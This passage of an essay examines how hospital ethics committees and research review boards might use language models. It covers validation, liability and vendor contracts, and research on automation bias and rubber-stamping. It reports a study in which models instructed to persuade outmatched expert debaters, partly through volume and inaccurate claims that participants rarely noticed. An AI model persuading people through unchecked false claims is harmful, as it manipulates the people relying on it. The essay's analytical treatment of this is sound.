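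In decision support, members question the model during their deliberations and receive a report with citations. It may be hard to tell a request for information from a request for advice, because members type both into the same box and the model answers both in the same confident prose. A hospital committee might ask how state law treats a patient's spoken wishes, and a lawyer can check that answer. The committee might then ask for advice on how much weight to give a remark the patient made ten years ago.

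Hospital ethics committees have no exempt category, but someone still decides which requests need a full consultation. If a model sorts those requests, a family whose request is screened out may never meet a consultant. The other uses fit hospital consultation less well, because a research board mostly reviews documents, while a hospital consultant learns much of what matters by talking to people.

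A committee would do better to list the questions that staff may put to a model than to allow "administrative" uses and forbid the rest. The list could include "Does this application include a consent form?" and leave out "Is this study low risk?" until someone has tested how the model answers it. A rule that allows "administrative" uses is less reliable because people can stretch the word's meaning. Seah told the journal *Science* that Chat-IRB could handle a board's more mundane matters and leave people free for the substantial ones. In the SPIRIT interview, he recalled this remark and asked what would follow if there were good reasons for the model to do the substantial work too.

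### How much of the backlog needs a model's judgment

The case for using these tools rests on real problems in ethics review. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite studies that found wide variation in how boards interpret the same rules, with very similar studies going to the full board in one place but not in another. Many offices are short of staff and have no searchable record of their past decisions. Some US offices consist of one person, as Seah told Kusterbeck, and delays can push investigators to rush their studies. Review is also expensive. Hosseini and colleagues quote accreditation figures for 2023 in which annual board budgets ranged from about $295,000 to $2.5 million.

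Delays may be worse where reviewers are unpaid. According to the SFA Foundation's *Rewriting ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence*, some approvals in Africa have taken as long as three years, and most reviewers are unpaid and have full-time jobs. A team led by the researcher Kombe has added an AI model to RHInnO Ethics, an online review system used by more than 30 committees in 10 African countries. The model summarises long trial documents but does not make final decisions.

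Yet many of the causes of delay that Porsdam Mann and colleagues list have little to do with ethical judgment. Applications arrive with missing documents and contradictory details, investigators answer queries late, and boards explain badly what they want changed. A tool that only checked applications for completeness, ideally before submission, could prevent a good part of this delay without estimating any risks. The case for letting a model write the risk assessment is weaker, because it would save time that a reviewer would otherwise spend thinking about the study.

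Inconsistency is a harder problem for the proposal. It would validate the model partly by comparing its output with the board's past decisions on similar cases. But the proposal criticises those same decisions as inconsistent, and a model could match them closely by reproducing their faults. After launch, auditors would compare the model's first output with the board's final decision, and developers would use the differences to train it further. But members will have read the output before deciding. If they start to agree with it more often, the model may have improved, or they may have stopped questioning its output, and auditors could not tell which. A board could find out by having some members decide a sample of cases without seeing the model's output.

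### Objections to the proposal

Hosseini and colleagues mainly object that boards have almost no guidance on using language models. They want rules on which review tasks a board may delegate to a model, at what stage, and what it must disclose. They also doubt that the expected savings will materialize in practice. Checking a model's work by hand is still the most reliable method, they write, but it is tedious and slow, and a locally run system requires spending on technical staff and computing power. Mistakes are also less likely to be noticed than in publishing, where readers can spot an absurd figure and force a retraction. Protocols and board decisions are rarely public, so an error may go unnoticed until a participant is injured.

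Keeping a person in the loop does not reassure them, because retracted papers containing AI-generated errors had passed authors, editors and peer reviewers. They conclude that some tasks should never go to a model, but leave experts in each field to decide which. They also hold on principle that value judgments must stay with people, though their evidence is mainly about whether the tools are ready. They cite a review of 42 AI applications for preparing IRB submissions, of which only four had any training specific to the purpose and only five could describe basics such as a board's role. That is a good reason to distrust those products, but it doesn't settle what a carefully built tool could do.

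Organisations that might fill the gap have mostly worked on related problems. The MRCT Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Clinical Research* describes a task force the centre convened with WCG, a company that runs commercial IRBs. The task force's 2025 framework helps boards review studies in which AI is the experimental treatment. In 2026 the task force turned to AI in research administration. Its list of topics includes protocol writing, site selection and recruitment, but not a board's own deliberations.

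Advarra's *New Framework Proposes Risk-Based Governance for AI in Clinical Development* (2026) also concerns trials rather than boards, but a committee could borrow its method. The framework, from an industry council that Advarra convened, calls for more oversight the more independently a system acts and the more directly it affects patients. By that test, a tool that files studies as exempt unless someone objects needs much closer supervision than one that lists missing signatures, even if the vendor sells both as screening tools.

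Moodley, Malpani and Reis have raised other concerns, about low- and middle-income countries. These are the cost of building such tools there, the review of research conducted in those countries, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment. Seah and his co-authors reply in *Chat-IRB for LMICs* (2026) that these concerns are not unique to poorer countries, though they concede that the hurdles there will probably be higher. They argue that a tool could guarantee a minimum standard of review where trained people are scarce, and could be a permanent training resource if foreign funding for ethics education ends. A single national system might also catch sponsors who move a study abroad because it would fail review at home, or who try one board after another until one approves.

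The reply is persuasive about the need, but committees with the fewest trained members also have the fewest people who can notice when the tool is wrong. A national system would also repeat the same mistake in every committee that used it. Some national body would have to validate the system and answer for it, since a volunteer reviewer at a district hospital could do neither.

*Should Research Ethics Committees Defer to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Seah, 2025), a conference abstract, goes further and argues that because most boards lack moral expertise, they should consider deferring to a well-constructed model trained for their work. Seah's slides, *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements* (2025), argue that boards ought to make appropriate ethical judgments, which requires skill in identifying and weighing moral considerations. Most boards have no member trained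 in this beyond a short course, and the slides claim there are good reasons to think that certain models will be more skilled, so boards should use them. Seah has in mind studies where ordinary intuition gives little help, such as a country's first trial in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

In the slides, Seah concludes that boards should use such a model to assist them, which is a weaker claim than that they should defer to it. To justify deference, he would need to show that a board does better by following the model than by arguing with it. He also offers little support for the model's expertise. He compares it with chatbots built to imitate particular philosophers, such as PeterSinger.AI, but offers no test on real protocols. If board members lack the training to question an output, as he told Kusterbeck, they could not recognise when they should not defer.

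Seah accepts that boards should appoint ethicists, and offers deference as a stopgap until they do. Even temporary deference would produce decisions that no member could explain. If a committee cares who answers for its decisions, his observation about training supports asking a model fewer moral questions when fewer members can check its moral reasoning. A board without an ethicist can still use a model to look for missing pages.

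### What the vendor leaves to the customer

Earp, who co-wrote the Chat-IRB proposal, asked in Kusterbeck's article who is ultimately responsible if the AI misses something important. The proposal describes testing and audits in detail but does not specify who must act if an audit goes badly. When SPIRIT's interviewer asked Seah about harm, he said that the field would have to develop its own framework for liability. A hospital that buys a tool now can't wait for that framework, and unless it negotiates, the vendor's paperwork will determine who is liable.

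Contracts for business software commonly disclaim any promise that the output is correct, make the customer responsible for checking it, and cap what the supplier will pay if something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital pays $20,000 a year for an ethics tool and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a bad analysis contributes to a death and the hospital has to compensate the family, the hospital can recover at most $20,000 from the supplier under that contract. Whether the family could sue the supplier directly is a separate matter of product liability.

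Usage policies can add to the customer's duties. If a policy permits medical or legal advice only when a qualified professional reviews it, the hospital must supply the professional. For ethics advice, it isn't obvious who qualifies. US states license doctors and lawyers but not ethicists. Ethics consultants can obtain a certificate, but many committee members have none. A cardiologist with an afternoon's ethics training might satisfy the policy's wording without being able to judge the model's argument. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, the legal scholar Sara Gerke asks whether a tool that helps with moral decisions should have to undergo the training that certified consultants receive.

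OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should behave, including on requests for professional advice and contested moral questions. These rules are useful to a committee choosing a model because they describe what the company is aiming for. But they are not a promise to customers that the model will follow them in a given case, and the company can revise them.

Unless the hospital negotiates otherwise, it must choose the tasks, write the prompts, find competent reviewers, tell patients what happened and pay for most of the harm. Most of these duties would belong with the hospital anyway, because its staff, unlike the vendor, know the patient. But if the duties are assigned only to "the hospital", the stroke patient's brother has no particular person to telephone.

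### One page for a hospital committee

In *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang and Xu (2026) recommend that hospitals keep audit trails, set up routes for escalating doubtful outputs, give patients a way to have errors corrected, and name who is responsible for each of these. The paper is conceptual and deals mainly with models that help clinicians communicate, so it offers no evidence that such arrangements work. Assigning the duties is still sound advice, and a hospital ethics committee could list who holds each one on a single page.

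| Duty | Who holds it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Permit tasks | The ethics committee, by vote | Lists the questions that staff may put to the model |
| Validate the tool | A clinical ethicist and a data specialist, neither of whom chose the product | Test each permitted task and report failures to the committee |
| Approve version changes | The hospital's AI oversight board, with an ethicist as a member | Repeats the tests before a new model or new standing instructions go live |
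| Keep logs | The committee's coordinator, with a locked copy in the IT department | Saves the prompt, the output, the version and the changes people made |
| Suspend use | The committee's chair or either validator, acting alone | Stops the tool at once; only the oversight board may restore it |
| Answer to the patient or family | The committee's chair, or a named deputy | Meets them, explains the reasons and arranges corrections |
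| Provide time and staff | The chief medical officer | Funds the duties above and answers if they go undone for lack of time |

Validation is the hardest duty, because validators have no reference answer for how much a patient's old remark should count. But they can check whether the model states the law correctly and keeps every important fact from the notes. They can also run the stroke case twice, asking once whether a tracheostomy would respect the man's wishes and once whether a single old remark is enough to rule one out. If the two recommendations conflict, the committee should not let staff ask the model for recommendations, though it might still allow summaries. The validators approve the tool for a particular task, and that approval should not extend to other tasks.

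Approval also goes out of date. In the Japanese pilot, GPT-4 extracted a study's objectives and background with full accuracy in 30% of runs and GPT-4o in 80%, so one model's test results are weak evidence of how the next will perform. In his SPIRIT interview, Seah described ChatGPT-4o as already retired. A vendor may also rewrite the standing instructions while the model stays the same, which could affect every analysis without a new version number appearing on screen.

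One person can stop the tool, but the whole board must agree to restart it, because a needless pause usually does little harm. The committee worked without a model before and can do so again for a week, but only if the hospital has kept enough people. Klugman told Relias Media that software is much cheaper than an ethicist's salary and that small hospitals are the most likely to let it replace one. Once a hospital has done that, the chair still has the power to suspend the tool but would find it hard to use, because she would have nobody to do the work.

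The chair should accept her role before the tool goes live and should be free to decline. If she has no say over which tasks the committee permits, can't see the logs and can't stop the tool, she is in a moral crumple zone. In the stroke case, this allocation would have given the brother the name of the person answerable for the recommendation. The chair would have had a record of the coordinator's wording and, if the validators had done their job, a warning that the model's recommendation might depend on it.

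A small hospital may not have a different person for each of the seven duties. One person can keep the logs and answer to families, but someone who relies on the tool every day is badly placed to validate it. A small committee could therefore borrow validators from a larger hospital or share them with neighbouring hospitals. A one-person office that can do neither should use the model only for clerical checks.

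### Terms that would give the vendor a share

The hospital can't validate a version it doesn't know about, so the contract should require the vendor to notify it of any change to the model or its standing instructions, and to keep the old version available while the validators test the new one. The vendor should disclose those instructions, at least in confidence. It should also tell all its customers when one of them discovers a serious error. Otherwise each hospital must find the same fault itself, possibly only after it has affected a patient.

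If someone is harmed, the hospital will need the vendor's help to reconstruct what happened. The contract could require the vendor to preserve its records, hand them over within a fixed time and send a named employee who can answer questions at an inquiry. If another company trained the model, the vendor should have to obtain matching commitments from that company. Otherwise, the vendor may be unable to tell the inquiry what changed in the model.

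The contract with a model's developer needs separate terms on confidentiality. Hosseini and colleagues warn that without clear contractual guarantees, a developer might store a board's applications, train future models on them or let unauthorised people see them. Ethics consultations contain equally sensitive material, such as family quarrels and a patient's last wishes.

Finally, financial liability gives the vendor a reason to keep its promises. The hospital could ask for a higher cap, or no cap, on the vendor's liability for losses caused by its own failures, such as an unannounced change or a known error that it concealed. It would be less reasonable to make the vendor pay whenever a recommendation is disputed, since the committee chose the question and accepted the answer. A small hospital has little bargaining power, and a large vendor may refuse to change its terms. In that case the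 committee should permit the model to be used for fewer tasks, because the hospital would carry nearly all the risk of a fault it cannot see or fix.

### Staff who use other chatbots

None of this applies to a coordinator who pastes the case into a chatbot on her own phone. Hosseini and colleagues concede that restrictions on AI would be extremely difficult to enforce and that some use may be undetectable. At Emplify Health-Gundersen, Harter's board began to suspect AI use when protocols no longer followed the expected format, but that method misses anyone who edits the text to fit the format.

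A ban alone would probably lead staff to hide their chatbot use, because they would still be short of time and would fear punishment. The hospital should give staff an approved tool that is good enough for the permitted tasks and a short list of things they must never do, starting with entering a patient's details into a personal account. It should also treat staff who promptly disclose unapproved use more leniently than those who conceal it. If the coordinator admits before the meeting that a chatbot drafted the analysis, a member can go back to the chart and rewrite the contested part, and the coordinator should face no penalty beyond a conversation. The hospital should handle any leak of patient information separately, under its privacy rules.

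Clinicians who ask a chatbot instead of the committee are harder to reach, because the committee has no authority over them. Hospital policy can require doctors who rely on a chatbot's ethical advice for a serious decision to record that they did so and to offer the family a consultation. The committee can make this easier by inviting doctors to bring the chatbot's answer to the consultation. A consultant can then give a second opinion and ask about anything the doctor left out of the prompt.

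## Reviewing a model's analysis without rubber-stamping it

A hospital can assign every duty and still have nobody who reads the model's analysis critically. In the stroke case, the members adopted the text with a few words changed. The result would look the same whether they had tested the argument or only corrected its style. Rubber-stamping means approving an analysis without the scrutiny that approval implies. Members usually slip into it without deciding to, reading the first few analyses closely and later ones less closely, for reasons that researchers have partly measured.

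### Why careful reading wears off

A committee with forty minutes for six cases has less than seven minutes for each. In that time a member can read a page of clear prose, but she can't also open the chart, find the note about the old remark and call the brother. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to a program when its output is harder to check independently. A committee member can look up a statute in a few minutes, but she can't look up how much weight to give an old remark, so she is most likely to defer on the point that most needs her judgment.

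The analysis also frames the case before the members have framed it themselves. In the stroke case it presents only two options, a tracheostomy or removing the tube. Someone who had started with the chart might have asked whether the doctors could continue ventilation for another week and see how much the man recovered. Reading the analysis wouldn't prompt that question, because nothing in the text indicates that an option is missing.

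Readers are less likely to suspect such gaps when the prose is good. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany. Some saw fluent, plausible answers as a source of bias, and three recalled being in danger of letting the output sway them. One pointed out that noticing an error takes some knowledge. This is a problem for a committee whose members have little training in ethics.

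Past success also makes people less careful. In the Journal of Hospital Ethics, DeRenzo warns that complacency in surgery will grow as AI tools work faster and succeed more often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much misplaced trust can reduce accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

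Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from that good start. A committee's model may also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. That would mean fewer bad analyses, but also longer runs of sound ones in which members lose the habit of checking.

Disagreeing with a model's analysis takes more work than agreeing. A member who accepts it need not write anything, while one who rejects it has to find the flaw, explain it to colleagues, draft a replacement and perhaps keep a family waiting another day. A committee can reduce this difference by asking all members, whether they agree or not, to write down the consideration that decided the matter for them.

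### Moral advice with and without an argument

The experiments closest to ethics advice use one imaginary case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. In 2023 Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether pushing the stranger would be right. ChatGPT had produced answers both for and against pushing, although the questions differed only in wording. Of the people who read advice to push, 63% judged pushing to be right, compared with 25% of those who read advice not to.

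Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether ChatGPT's advice had swayed people because its arguments were good. They deleted the arguments from some of the answers, leaving only the advice. They also told some participants that the advice came from "a moral advisor", without mentioning ChatGPT. They analysed the judgments of 1,269 people, all of whom could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The table gives the share in each group who judged pushing to be right.

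| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source had a statistically detectable effect on whether participants followed the advice. They did find ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument, rating it 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one. Krügel and colleagues think that people accept advice on a dilemma because it relieves them of a painful choice, and afterwards find it plausible to justify having taken it. The ratings fit this explanation, but the experiment did not measure relief.

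If they are right, a committee member may sincerely say that the model's reasons persuaded her when they had little to do with her decision. Medical students seem to have similar trouble judging a model's effect on them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. These students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them. A chair who asks her colleagues whether they relied too much on the analysis shouldn't expect a reliable answer.

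The trolley experiment took participants about five minutes and paid them $1.25. They had no patient, no colleagues and nobody to justify their answer to. Every group received advice, so the results show how much the effects of opposite advice differed, not how far either piece moved people from the view they would have formed alone. ChatGPT gave the advice in December 2022 and had stopped taking sides on this dilemma by the time the paper appeared. Committee members know far more about their cases than these participants did, but they also have a stronger wish to be relieved of the decision, because a real person may die.

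### Doctors with faulty advice

Although their subject is further from ethics, experiments with doctors are closer to the setting of ethics advice, because the participants are professionals who know they are responsible for the answer. In an experiment that both *AI Consilium* (2026) and *From model failure to system harm* summarise, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians case descriptions with advice from an AI system. Systematically biased advice lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and visual explanations of the system's output did not significantly reduce this loss.

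A trial from the summer of 2025 tested whether training helps doctors catch a language model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

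Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, so if all of the loss came from the three faulty ones, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that roughly 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so most of them risked being misled. Medical students also miss many errors. In the Journal of Hospital Ethics, Ménard and Bramstedt cite a test of 148 final-year UK students in which a median of only 61% identified a model's errors in clinical cases.

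These results probably also apply to factual errors in a model's analysis, such as a misquoted statute or a wrong prognosis. An ethics committee may do worse than the doctors did, because the doctors were checking work in their own field. The size of the effect on moral judgments, which can't be checked against an agreed answer, is unknown.

### A model against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far models and people could move the opinions of ordinary online participants. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with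 a chat on a neutral subject, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to have come from volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to a human debater's length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Participants rarely noticed false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

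The researchers had told the models to persuade, whereas a committee asks for an analysis, and the participants had no duty to check anything. The result still gives a committee a reason to keep the analysis short. Members can check five claims against the chart, but they will have to take most of forty on trust. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which is little help to a committee that has to advise the doctors the same afternoon.

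None of these experiments tested a committee on real ethics cases. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare, 88 of them on diagnosis. The least studied work was administration and documentation, where staff check a machine's draft and sign it off, and this is the work most like signing an ethics recommendation. Only 11 studies examined it, and only four of those measured the quality of the output against a correct answer. Strong and colleagues also found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

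### Signing without reading at Cigna

Health insurance provides an example of sign-off with hardly any review. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal records, that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. It passed mismatches to a doctor, who could sign the denials in batches without opening a patient's file. At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

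Cigna disputed this account. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and helped doctors get paid faster for common procedures. It also said the review came after treatment, so nobody lost care. The average review time doesn't show how much attention a particular claim received. But no doctor can read a patient's file in a second or two, so the doctor cannot have read the file before a typical denial.

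Members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and that Cigna had used an algorithm instead. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed. The ruling addressed only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case, and did not establish how the doctors had worked. Whether a review meets legal requirements is also a separate question from whether it does any good.

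Doctors signed off on PxDx's output without any persuasive prose to sway them, because they had a huge number of claims and a button that disposed of many at once. Their situation is much closer to that of a research office where an administrator confirms "exempt" dozens of times a week because a model has proposed it than to that of a hospital committee that meets a family and discusses one patient for half an hour. An office like that should remove any button that approves several applications together, and it should record how long the administrator had each one open.

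### Remedies and the evidence for them

Members could each write down a provisional recommendation and the main reason for it before they open the model's analysis. Nine of the trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed already used a model to check an assessment they had formed themselves. The order seems to make little difference to overall accuracy. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders among 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 85% for those who saw the model's opinion first, 82% for those who saw it second, and 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. But these averages don't show which order better protects against the model's errors.

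Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a model's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of those the doctor gave up the right answer. All the doctors had recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, so this step clearly wasn't enough to prevent such errors. It may have helped somewhat, but the study had no group that saw the model's answer first for comparison. Committing to an answer in writing could also make people resist good advice as well as bad.

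The stronger argument for the practice is that it helps members answer for their recommendations. If the chair wrote on Monday that the remark mattered because the man had made it while watching his own father die on a ventilator, she can give the brother a reason she held before she read the model's analysis. The notes also show how often members changed their minds after reading the analysis, and in which direction. A committee that must explain its reasons should adopt the practice for these benefits, even if its recommendations turn out no better.

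Another remedy is to have one member write the strongest case against the model's conclusion. In the stroke case, she would argue that the remark was ten years old, that the man was healthy when he made it and had no idea what a tracheostomy involves, and that his brother knew him too. None of these trials tests this remedy. The trolley experiment offers some indirect support, because people there followed whatever advice they received, and a member who reads two opposed cases has no single piece of advice to follow. A member who has spoken to the brother is better placed to write the opposing case than the model, which would probably work from the same summary and miss the same facts.

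Checking the model's sources is essential, but a source that seems to support a wrong answer can make that answer harder to reject. In the dermatology study, the model was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors who rated its sources thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. But when the model was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and doctors who were already inclined to agree with the model may have been quicker to see support.

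False reassurance is a greater risk in ethics, because a source can be real, relevant and accurately quoted without settling the case. For example, a model may cite a professional guideline that tells doctors to respect a patient's earlier wishes. A member who looks it up will find the citation accurate and feel reassured, but the guideline doesn't specify whether a comment made ten years ago in good health counts as a wish about this treatment.

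The committee also needs to check the facts behind the analysis. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight types of error in the work of AI agents that use electronic health records, then asked other models to find them. The reviewing models needed to see what the records had returned to catch errors that the agent's final answer could hide. Seeing the agent's reasoning added little. This result may not hold for human reviewers, but it supports the usual method of ethics consultants, who read the chart and talk to those involved. In the stroke case, someone should ask the daughter what her father said, what prompted it and whether he ever said it again, and ask the brother what he remembers. The model can't ask them, and their answers may change the case more than rereading the analysis would.

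A minimum review time would have stopped approvals like those at Cigna, but it doesn't ensure careful reading. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed faulty advice, and a committee member can leave the analysis open while she answers her email. The rule works better for catching rushed reviews. If someone approves a two-page analysis after forty seconds, the coordinator can send it back.

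Software can also warn readers about particular outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such warnings on two groups of doctors with AI training, 72 in all. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on the average accuracy rating from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

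This is encouraging for factual questions. On moral ones, three models could agree because they were trained on much the same books, and many models may share the tendency to balance four principles that Rahimzadeh saw in ChatGPT. Their agreement could then give committee members one more reason to stop reading. A committee could sensibly use such a warning for the legal and medical statements in an analysis, but not for its recommendation.

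### What an override rate hides

A hospital that wants to know whether its committee really reviews the model's work might count how often members reject it. Suppose they reject it in six of 200 cases a year, or 3%. The model's analyses could usually be sound, or members could be approving them without checking carefully.

| | Model wrong in 3% of cases | Model wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
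| Faulty analyses | 6 | 20 |
| Faults the members catch | 6 | 6 |
| Faults they miss | 0 | 14 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

The committee's records look the same whether the review is perfect or 14 patients or families a year receive advice based on a faulty analysis. A higher override rate wouldn't necessarily be better, because people sometimes reject sound advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected an image model's suggestion 104 times after first reaching a different diagnosis, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases.

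To tell the two situations apart, the hospital has to know how many faults the members miss. It can estimate this by having one of the validators plant faults, called seeded errors, in sound analyses. The validator could leave out the brother's objection, describe the old remark as a written directive, or name the wrong relative as the legal decision-maker. Members would know that some analyses contain seeded errors, but only the validator would know which ones and where.

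Suppose the validator plants 20 errors over the year and the members catch six, a detection rate of 30%. With so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 15% to 52%. If all six of the ordinary overrides caught genuine faults, a 30% detection rate implies about 20 genuine faults in the year, 14 of which the members missed. At the ends of the interval, they would have missed about 6 or about 35. The committee still couldn't say exactly how bad its review was, but it could rule out that its override rate was 3% because only 3% of the model's analyses were faulty.

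This calculation assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the validator plants obvious mistakes, it will overstate the share of real errors that the committee catches. The calculation also assumes that every override was justified, which the middle ear study gives reason to doubt. If only two of the six overrides were justified, the members wrongly rejected four sound analyses, and the same detection rate would imply about seven real faults, five of which they missed.

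Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. If members caught 30 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 22% and 40%. A committee with 200 cases a year can hardly plant errors in half of them, but several hospitals that use the same tool could pool their results. They should report each type of error separately, such as omitted facts and legal mistakes, because a committee with a good lawyer may catch every misquoted statute and still overlook relatives the analysis left out.

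Planting errors in live cases is risky, because a false statement about a patient can stay in someone's mind even after the validator corrects it. Hospital committees should therefore use closed cases with the names and details changed, even though members may guess that these are exercises and read them more carefully than usual, in which case the result will overstate how well they normally read. A research office can more safely hide planted errors among real work by adding invented applications to the queue, because no investigator is waiting for an answer to them.

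Seeds only work for errors that everyone would recognise as errors. For moral judgments, a committee could borrow the design of the trolley experiment. Using a closed case, the validator gives half of the members an analysis that favours the tracheostomy and the other half an equally good one that opposes it. Each member then writes a recommendation alone. If most members in both groups side with the analysis they received, they are deferring to it, and the validator can tell this without knowing which recommendation was right.

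The response to a poor result should depend on the type of error. If members catch only 30% of omitted facts, telling them to concentrate will probably not help much, given that trained doctors did so badly. The committee should instead have a person, not the model, summarise the chart. If members follow whichever moral analysis they receive, the model shouldn't write recommendations for them.

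## Deliberating and voting when a model has already given an opinion

When one member of a nine-person committee skims the model's analysis, the other eight are a safeguard only if each reads it as carefully as they would if deciding alone. Experiments on groups give reasons to doubt that they do, and members who expect their colleagues to accept the model's opinion have even less reason to think their own reading matters.

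### What people do when others could act

In the classic experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students in separate rooms discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and in one of them the speaker seemed to have a seizure, choking and pleading for help. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. The figure fell to 62% when they believed one other person was listening and to 31% when they believed four were.

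The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said they had known about the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did. A chair who asks members whether they left the checking to others may therefore get a sincere but mistaken answer.

None of the students could tell what the other listeners were doing. Committee members who read an analysis at home the night before a meeting are in the same position, and each may assume that somebody else is comparing it with the chart. If five readers each have an independent 31% chance of catching a fault, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, which is no better than a single reader with an 85% chance. A committee can use this reasoning but not the figures, because they come from 52 students and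 an emergency that nobody could miss, and a fault in a fluent analysis is much easier to overlook.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people are more willing to cause harm knowingly when they doubt that their choice is pivotal, meaning that the outcome depends on it. In Bonn, 124 people decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. Another 128 made the same choice in groups of eight, where eight mice died if anyone took the money. Participants learned afterwards that these were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise all have died. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. At least one person in every group took it, so every group's mice died. Participants took the money more often when they thought it less likely that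 all seven others would spare the mice.

The result held when Falk and colleagues replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups. When participants made the choice again, the share hardly changed among those deciding alone but rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups, whose members had just learned that someone had already destroyed the first donation. A committee that reviews a model's work every week has far more opportunities to learn that objecting rarely changes anything.

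Nobody pays committee members to approve a harmful recommendation, though approving it does save them reading time. They also usually believe the recommendation is right. The experiment therefore applies better to members who have doubts and keep quiet than to members who have no doubts.

### When the partner is a machine

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) compared human and computer partners in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*. Participants chose between an equal split that gave everyone €10 and an unequal one that gave each decider €12 and another person €2. Some decided alone, some with another participant, and some with a computer that made selfish choices as often as people had in earlier sessions. With either kind of partner, the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it.

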